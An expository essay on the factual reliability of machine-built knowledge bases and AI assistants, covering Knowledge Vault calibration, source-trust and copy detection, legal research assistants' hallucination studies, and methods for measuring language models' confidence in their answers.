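The result is good, but the test was unusual because the rule excluded every question that Freebase could not answer, and the Vault was meant to fill those gaps. According to the fusion study, 60% of the triples had no label. The calibration might well have held for these triples too, but the test could not measure it.

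Human raters checked 1,000 triples from ten relations, which gives some idea of how much the rule's labelling errors affected the results. They could not settle 305 of the triples. On the rest, the full system's AUROC was 0.96 by the rule's labels and 0.87 by the raters'. The AUROC of the prior alone fell from 0.94 to 0.84, while that of the extractors alone fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, probably because the prior had learned Freebase's omissions along with its facts. Dong and colleagues considered the drop small enough to justify the rule. But they used the raters' labels only to test ranking, so it remained unknown whether raters would judge 90% of the triples with a probability of 0.9 to be true.

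### Telling a false page from a faulty extractor

An entry can be false because a page is wrong or because an extractor misread a correct page. Rating websites by their accuracy requires separating these two kinds of error, or good sites will be rated lower because of bad extractors. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) proposed a model that first estimates whether each page states the extracted value, and then whether that value is true.

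The first step uses each extractor's recall R, the chance that it reports a statement that is on the page, and its false-report rate Q, the chance that it reports one that is not. A report adds ln(R/Q) to the evidence that the page contains the statement. The absence of a report adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is negative for any extractor better than chance.

The researchers' example uses five extractors to find Obama's nationality on eight pages. Four pages state USA, two state Kenya and two state neither. The extractors report USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, so a simple count is a tie. But the extractors differ in quality. The best one has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so the score for an answer rises by 4.6 if it reports that answer and falls by 4.6 if it doesn't. A poor one has R = 0.33 and Q = 0.22, so its report adds only 0.4. On one of the Kenya pages, only this poor extractor reports USA.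 Adding its 0.4 to the penalties for missing reports gives 0.4 − 4.6 − 0.7 − 4.5 = −9.4. Starting from even odds, that leaves a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that the page really states USA.

The second step compares the answers the pages state. Suppose each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers. The chance that a page gives any particular wrong answer is 4%, so it is 15 times as likely to give the true answer as a given false one. Four pages state USA, which gives it a weight of 15⁴, or 50,625. Two pages state Kenya, which gives it a weight of 15², or 225. The nine countries that no page mentions get a weight of 1 each. The probability of USA is therefore 50,625/50,859, or 99.5%.

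Nobody knows the quality of the pages or extractors beforehand, so the program starts with a guess, such as 80% accuracy for every page, and uses it to estimate the probability that each fact is true. It then resets each page's estimated accuracy to the average probability of the facts on it, updates its estimates of the extractors' quality in a similar way, and repeats the cycle.

The researchers applied the model to 2.8 billion triples and obtained trust scores for 5.6 million websites. They then checked by hand ten facts from each of 100 sites with scores above 0.9. To pass, a site needed at least nine of the ten to be true, correctly extracted, relevant to the site's topic and not trivial. Of the 100 sites, 85 passed. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films gets credit for stating that the films are in Hindi, and none failed because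 of false facts.

The scores also differed from PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Only 20 of the 85 sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. These checks support the high scores much better than the low ones, because nobody sampled low-scoring sites to see how many were accurate.

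The gain was smaller for the facts themselves. When both the old and the new model started from Freebase's labels, they were almost equally well calibrated. The new model ranked facts better but could assign a probability to only 86% of them, compared with 95% for the old one.

### When many pages agree

Both systems generally raise the probability of a fact when more sites state it, which is reasonable only if the sites found it out independently. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five websites list the employers of five researchers. The first site is right about all five. The third is right about two, and the fourth and fifth copy from it. A majority vote then gives the wrong employer for three researchers. The Vault counted each website only once, so a site couldn't raise a fact's probability by repeating it on many pages, but sites that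 copied from each other were still counted separately.

Copy detection looks for shared mistakes. Suppose two independent sites are each right 80% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. They will both give the right answer 64% of the time, but the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). If one site copies everything from the other, these figures become 80% and 20%. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 50. The program then gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers.

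Copy detection requires knowing which answers are wrong, but the vote is supposed to establish that, so the program alternates between estimating which answers are wrong and which sources copy. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), this made fusion 10 to 100 times slower with only 55 sources and 16,000 items, and *Knowledge-Based Trust* left open the problem of scaling it to billions of pages. On extracted facts, copy detection can also mistake an extractor's systematic error for copying. Such errors spread widely, and in the fusion study even triples with 1,000 supporting combinations of page and extractor were right only 75% of the time. Agreement among different extractors was a better sign of correctness than agreement among pages.

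Sites can agree on something false even when they don't copy each other. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared stock data from 55 websites and flight data from 38, all collected in 2011. Only 70% of the correct values were given by a majority of sites, and more than 10% were not the most common value. Methods that weighted the sources found the correct value for 96% of items on average. However, the correct stock values were decided by a vote among five popular financial sites, so part of that 96% measures agreement with those sites.

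About a fifth of the conflicts in the stock and flight data came from outdated values. The Vault also had trouble with time, because it treated each triple as either true or false. Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Larry Page held the job when the Vault's developers wrote their paper, so a triple naming either man as chief executive is true for some period. Freebase attached start and end dates to some facts, and the developers planned to do the same. They expected this to be difficult because a page's date does not show how long a fact on it remained true. A stored probability also stays the same until someone runs the pipeline again, even if the world has changed.

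Rare facts, unlike much-copied ones, have too few sources. Half of the triples each came from a single page, and only about 30% of these were right. *Knowledge-Based Trust* pooled pages that had very few facts with others from the same site. This gives a better estimate of the page's reliability, but the fact still has only one source.

### Facts taken from language models

Knowledge Vault is now mainly of historical interest. Dong (2014) said in a talk that Google's Knowledge Graph, which supplies facts for its search results, required 99% accuracy, so facts with a probability of 0.9 did not qualify. In *Generations of Knowledge Graphs*, Dong (2023) wrote that extraction from the whole web had produced less than researchers expected. The Vault's extractors found about 100 million high-confidence facts when the Knowledge Graph already had 18 billion facts. The Knowledge Graph later grew to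 more than 500 billion, and Dong concluded that well-curated databases were still the best source for such facts.

Some researchers now build knowledge graphs by querying a language model. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about everything named in the answers, and so on for 70 days. A smaller model checked whether each name referred to something already stored, so Munich the city and *Munich* the film have separate entries. The result, GPTKB 2.0, contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things and cost $6,992 in model fees.

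*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that human annotators checked 200 of its triples, chosen at random, against web sources and found 94.5% true and 2% false. The rest could not be settled and were rated plausible or implausible. With a sample this small, the share of true triples in the whole store could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. A language model judged 1,000 triples and rated 92.8% true, but only 80% when it did not see the description stored with each subject. The previous version, *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), drew 100 million triples from GPT-4.1, and 75.5% of them were true. It identified things by name alone, so the 80% may be the fairer comparison.

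GPTKB 2.0 gives no probability or source for its triples. Users can trace how the program decided which Munich a triple refers to, but not why the triple should be true. They know that about 19 in 20 entries are right, but have no probabilities to help them identify the wrong ones. For example, the store lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21, partly because it sometimes treats a country and its government as separate things.

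Accuracy also depends on what one asks the model to write. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked every claim. In GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, they verified 68.4% of the claims, found 1.2% to be false, and could neither confirm nor refute the other 30.5%.

Language models can also check proposed facts, with mixed success so far. In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) used small language models to build a table of rare diseases and their symptoms. Their program proposes rules, for example that every disease with tremor and two other symptoms also impairs speech, and the model searches retrieved medical texts for a counterexample. The tables' entries scored between 0.29 and 0.52 on F1, a measure that combines the share of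 entries that are correct with the share of correct entries found, where 1 is perfect. Even when the researchers fixed the lists of diseases and symptoms in advance, the models had difficulty matching symptoms to diseases.

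## Answers with citations: legal research assistants and company knowledge bases

Citations give readers a place to check each statement, which GPTKB 2.0 does not. Lawyers rely heavily on citations because they have to support their arguments with statutes and earlier court decisions, which judges look up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023, both launched assistants that apply retrieval-augmented generation to their own databases and link to the sources.

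In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, a post on the LexisNexis website, Wellen wrote that Lexis+ AI "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but added that the promise "is not perfection". Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", as quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). But Thomson Reuters says its assistant's homepage has warned users since the launch that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies".

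The LexisNexis claim covers only "linked" citations. The company's chief product officer told LawNext that a link lets the user open the source, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. LexisNexis is therefore promising only that the linked document exists. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool could keep such a promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling on school segregation.

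### From a question to a linked case

To find relevant passages, the assistant typically converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for passages with similar numbers, often alongside a keyword search. The software gives the best matches and the question to a language model, which writes the answer. The software also adds links and looks up the cited cases in a citator, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Westlaw's KeyCite, which records how later courts have treated each case. The companies publish few details, but their assistants list the documents they retrieved. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the answers and could often work out where an error probably began.

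Knowing what to search for takes some legal reasoning, and searches can go wrong when similar words have different legal meanings. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The assistant relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters assistant, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence.

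A case on the right subject may still have no authority over the question, because it comes from another state, concerns another statute or is no longer law. For example, Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches from *Arturo D.* as valid and supported it by citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* A citator may miss such errors, because a valid case can describe a rule that is no longer law. In another answer, Lexis+ AI gave an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it took the standard from was still good law, so the citator Shepard's showed a positive symbol beside it.

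The model can also find the right case but misread it. The holding, the court's decision on the point of law, matters most, but judgments also recount the facts, the parties' arguments and the rulings of lower courts. Westlaw's assistant said the Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, when the Court had held the opposite. In a case about the online game Second Life, the assistant attributed to the court a policy that the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.

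Finally, the link may lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's assistant, by contrast, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text, and leaves out any that KeyCite marks with a red flag. If so, the reader gets no warning that the rule is outdated.

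*Legal hallucination* includes much more than invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a source justifies the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. Most of that information lies outside the cited passage, so a program that compares only the claim with the passage cannot check it.

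### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, put 202 questions to the three assistants and to GPT-4, which had to answer from memory. They preregistered the study on March 22, 2024, filing the questions and the plan before collecting the answers. They therefore could not choose questions they already knew the tools would get wrong, although they had tried one of the 202 beforehand.

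Eighty questions concerned general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation material. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

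The researchers graded correctness and grounding separately. An answer with any false information was incorrect. They called a correct answer grounded if valid references supported its main claims, misgrounded if it cited sources that did not support them, and ungrounded if it cited nothing. A hallucination was any answer that was either incorrect or misgrounded. They illustrated this with invented answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

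| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded 48 of them and gave the same final grade in 85.4% of cases.

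| Assistant | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI seems as reliable as Lexis+ AI when incomplete answers are included, but less reliable when they are left out. All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but when they did answer, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

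Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. Errors appeared in 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers. At the same rate per word, they would appear in about 31% of Westlaw's. The actual figure was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

The assistants failed at different steps. Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination, and some hallucinations had several.

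| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A language model that reads more carefully would probably have helped Westlaw most, since Westlaw's searches often returned useful documents. It would have helped Lexis+ AI less, because a model can't use a case that the search missed.

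### What the companies objected to

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's main assistant. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practical guides and checklists rather than the full body of cases and statutes. The company said the product was not intended for this use. A law firm's head of knowledge services reported that the Westlaw assistant had correctly answered a question that the paper used to show Ask Practical Law AI failing.

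This was a fair objection, and Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw assistant. They ran the same questions on it and added the results on May 30. It answered more of them accurately than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, showed about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard questions, and they say their rates are not estimates for everyday use. Both results can be right, but a lawyer still can't tell which rate applies to a given question.

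LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers used a broader definition of hallucination than usual, and that it had released an improved version in late April. It also advertised the study in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which highlighted that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The broader definition seems justified, because a lawyer who relies on a real but irrelevant case has still made an unsupported argument.

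### Newer tools and newer tests

These rates describe products from the spring of 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. According to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*, Google and Anthropic now also sell legal products that connect their models to outside legal databases.

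In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, gave 200 questions from American law firms to three AI legal assistants (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. *VLAIR* (2025) reports that the legal assistants scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%, with accuracy counting for half of the overall score and the quality of sources for 40%.

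ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised tools, but scored 6 points below their average for sources. A specialised database thus seems to have improved sources more than accuracy. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved several jurisdictions.

An 80% accuracy score does not imply a 20% hallucination rate. Graders could give partial credit, and the questions told the tools which body of law to search. A misleading citation lowered only a separate score, whereas the Stanford researchers would have failed the whole answer. The test did not include any LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. The results suggest that legal assistants had become useful by 2025, but they can't be used to measure how far hallucination rates had fallen since 2024.

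The evidence on citations is less encouraging, though thinner. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented more citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both models are now old, and the finding concerns general chatbots. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. For example, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that doesn't show one.

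Court records do not settle the matter, because the number of cases depends on the tools but also on how many people use AI in court, how carefully they check it and how often somebody notices an error. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. But Keckley (2026) reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

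### When the company's own page is wrong

Companies use the same method to answer questions from staff and customers, drawing on their own policies, manuals and help pages. These collections rarely have anything like a citator. Editors at LexisNexis and Westlaw record when a court overrules a case, but an old refund policy can stay on a company's server next to its replacement with nothing to show which one applies. An assistant may then accurately quote the old policy.

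Companies can manage this by recording on each page a named owner responsible for keeping it correct, a review date by which the owner must next confirm it, and the customers, countries or products it covers. The stated scope keeps the system from using a rule for domestic flights to answer a question about an international one. The search then skips any page that has no approval or has passed its review date. Qriton's *Knowledge Base*, a demonstration by a software vendor, shows part of this approach. It either answers with a citation or refuses and gives the reason, and a named reviewer must approve corrections to the documents.

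The software has to block expired pages before the model writes its answer. If it only hides the links to those pages, it repeats the fault that Magesh and colleagues suspected in Westlaw, where the citation disappeared but the outdated rule stayed in the text.

A review date guarantees that somebody approved the page on a certain day. Suppose an airline reviews its refund page every 90 days. If the policy changes at a random time between reviews and nobody tells the page's owner, the page will be wrong for 45 days on average while still counting as verified. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but take more staff time, and whenever a review lapses, the page goes out of use and the assistant can answer fewer questions. Updating the page as part of every policy change takes less staff time, if people remember to do it.

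None of these controls would have helped Jake Moffatt, because the Air Canada page the chatbot linked to was already correct, and the chatbot's reply contradicted it. To catch the error, the airline needed to compare the reply with the page, or with its written rules, before showing it to him.

Software can check whether sources support a claim, though not yet with certainty. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which one model classifies each retrieved passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. A second step combines these results, because an answer may depend on several passages. For example, one page may define "immediate family" and another may set the deadline for a refund. The system answers only if the passages as a whole support the claim.

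On a test with passages deliberately removed or answers altered, the checker averaged an F1 of 0.91 across the labels "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o as the judge. But even when it answered only the 30% of questions on which it scored highest, 16% of those answers lacked sufficient support. On a separate collection of hallucinations, GPT-4o was better at detecting unsafe answers, with an F1 of 0.74 compared with the checker's 0.33. A company would need to test this kind of checker on errors from its own assistant.

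Filtering passages statistically before they reach the model also depends on the search. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter's guarantee failed on financial documents where the search had trouble finding the right passage.

### The price of checking

A working citation guarantees that the reader can open the source and compare it with the answer. How useful this is depends on how long the comparison takes. Moffatt could have found the contradiction by clicking a link and reading one page. A lawyer checking a cited case has to read it, separate the holding from the rest, and find out whether later decisions have changed the law.

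Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that most errors do little harm if lawyers follow this routine. If the answer is right but the reference is wrong, lawyers will notice when they read the reference. A false sentence in an otherwise correct answer often contradicts the sentences around it. Dahn conceded that entirely wrong answers are more dangerous, because the cited sources don't always reveal the error, but said they were rare in the company's tests. Magesh and colleagues are more worried about subtle errors, since a real citation can make a false statement look verified.

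Both sides agree that lawyers must check. Even with an error rate of 1%, Dahn wrote, "100% of answers need to be checked". The rule for acting on an uncertain answer, L/(L + G), shows when that is true. If checking an answer takes ten minutes, skipping the check at 99% accuracy is worthwhile only when a mistake would do less harm than losing 16.5 hours, which is 99 times as long. A mistake in a court filing can easily do more harm than that. Engadget reports that a disciplinary tribunal ordered an Ontario lawyer to pay $31,150 after he used filings that were drafted with the chatbot Grok and contained fake citations. An error does much less harm in a first look at an unfamiliar area of law, where the lawyer will read the cases anyway.

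Checking an assistant's answers takes up some of the time it saves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without getting firm measurements of efficiency gains, because the need to review the output made them hard to quantify. An assistant can still be useful if it leads lawyers to the right cases faster than an ordinary search, and Magesh and colleagues recommend using one as a first step in research.

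Checking once may not be enough either. Two partners at a Maryland firm had to explain inaccurate quotations in briefs based on cases they had researched in Westlaw. They said an AI tool had introduced the errors while editing the text, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026).

Citations may also encourage people to check less. Legal Cheek's *Hallucinations top lawyers’ AI worry list, research finds* (2026) reports a LexisNexis survey of 543 British legal professionals in which 81% said they felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier. LexisNexis sells such a product, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone opened the links. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

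## How well language models judge their own answers

Few people have time to check every citation an assistant gives them. With a reliable confidence estimate for each answer, they could decide which to check first, and in principle the language model can supply that estimate. Even models that state invented facts confidently often produce usable signs of which answers are wrong. How useful these signs are depends on the model, the questions and the method used to extract them.

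### Ways to get a confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence in its answer is the probability it gave to the answer's tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. Long answers get low probabilities even when they are right, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Both measures mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

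In a method called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token for "true" as the model's confidence. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer, or ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Finally, they can use answers already marked right or wrong to train a classifier that predicts the mark from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

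| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the output tokens | One short request |
| Stated number | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Several more answers, plus comparing them |
| Activation classifier | Activations, and answers marked right or wrong | Almost none once trained |

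Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities and activations, so outsiders can only ask a model to state its confidence or ask it the same question repeatedly. A good result with one method doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when the confidence numbers it states are not, or the reverse.

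### Semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times can help reveal errors, because many errors change from one answer to the next. When researchers asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such arbitrary errors confabulations and detect them by measuring how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary.

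The program samples several answers, ten in most of the experiments. A language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the answers. (A fuller version also uses the token probabilities, but the two performed similarly.)

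Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question five times, with KRAS G12C three times, KRAS G12D once and EGFR once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits.

Five answers with different meanings would give the maximum entropy, log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If all five answers have the same meaning, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 1 × log₂ 1, which is zero. A model that repeats an error five times therefore scores zero, as does one that gives the right answer five times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training text contained a common misconception.

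The program can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program treated these answers as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' final activations. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions (distribution shift). Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old, and the classifier was simple, so its score is weak evidence of how well activation classifiers could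 do today.

Longer texts need more steps, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4 and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This method separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. However, checking one paragraph takes dozens of requests, which may be too slow for a customer waiting for a reply.

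### Asking for a number

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes much less computation. In the multiple-choice test ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, models give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote its 200 questions and keep them private so that models can't be trained on them. The questions are of four kinds, with 50 of each. Some require careful arithmetic, and some require following objects through a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in it. Others are about a particular word in a well-known book. The last 50 have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

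Each of the 15 models answered all the questions three times. The main measure was the Brier score (lower is better).

| Test-taker | Brier score | Right answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
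| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 | 25% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly better Brier score, but the difference disappeared with rounding and was smaller than the variation between runs, so these two models are weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ. The human tester is a better example, with fewer right answers than either model but almost the same Brier score, because the tester's stated confidence matched the results more closely. The tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so that person's Brier score of 0.105 is not a general human standard.

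Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst of the five models that did worse than guessing. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of the answers in the high group were wrong. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse at the high one, at 0.121.

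Multiple-choice questions differ from most real use because the user must already know the possible answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) instead asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 open-ended trivia questions. They dropped one question because its answer was disputed and compared several kinds of confidence on the other 99.

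| Confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), stated as a number in a second request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The stated numbers ranked the answers very well, and agreement between repeats did much worse. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight appeared in all three repeats, so their semantic entropy was zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because Meyer and colleagues used only three repeats and matched the wording of answers rather than their meaning. But Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size and might catch up. The exact scores are rough because each model made so few errors.

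The models' stated confidences had Brier scores of 0.042 and 0.049, far better than any on ConfidenceBench, but mostly because the questions were easier. Both models answered more than 90% of them correctly, so a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy would have scored 0.083 and 0.074.

The wording of the request also affects how models rate their answers. Meyer and colleagues asked the models again about the same answers, once for the probability of being right and once for the probability of being wrong. Depending on the model and the wording, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A company that acts on such a threshold would have to use the same wording every time and check calibration with that wording.

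The automatic grader also marked seven correct answers wrong, for example because the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. When a confident correct answer is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence, so faulty answer keys can make models seem worse calibrated than they are.

In a smaller test on biographies, DeepSeek Flash's confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, so this result is little more than an illustration. Still, a reader who saw "83%" beside a false claim would probably not have checked it.

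### Why models bluff

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and to the tests that developers use afterwards. They show that a model would learn to write some falsehoods during pretraining even if every sentence in its training text were true.

It compares writing true statements with the task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the language, and half are plausible false statements drawn at random. A language model can take this quiz if one labels a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

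share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of errors on the quiz − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 holds for both kinds of quiz error. If the model labels a false statement as true, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz. The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the quiz.

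The other kind of error is a true statement labelled false. Suppose such statements make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the quiz. If δ is close to zero, the model also assigns about 10% of its probability to statements below the cutoff. Each true statement there gets at most 1/E, so all of them together get at most V/E. This is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber truths, so nearly all of the 10% goes to falsehoods.

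Birthdays fit these conditions, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When a birthday is missing from the training text, a model has no basis for choosing the right date, so it must sometimes write a wrong one. The bound for birthdays comes from an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how many are missing. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

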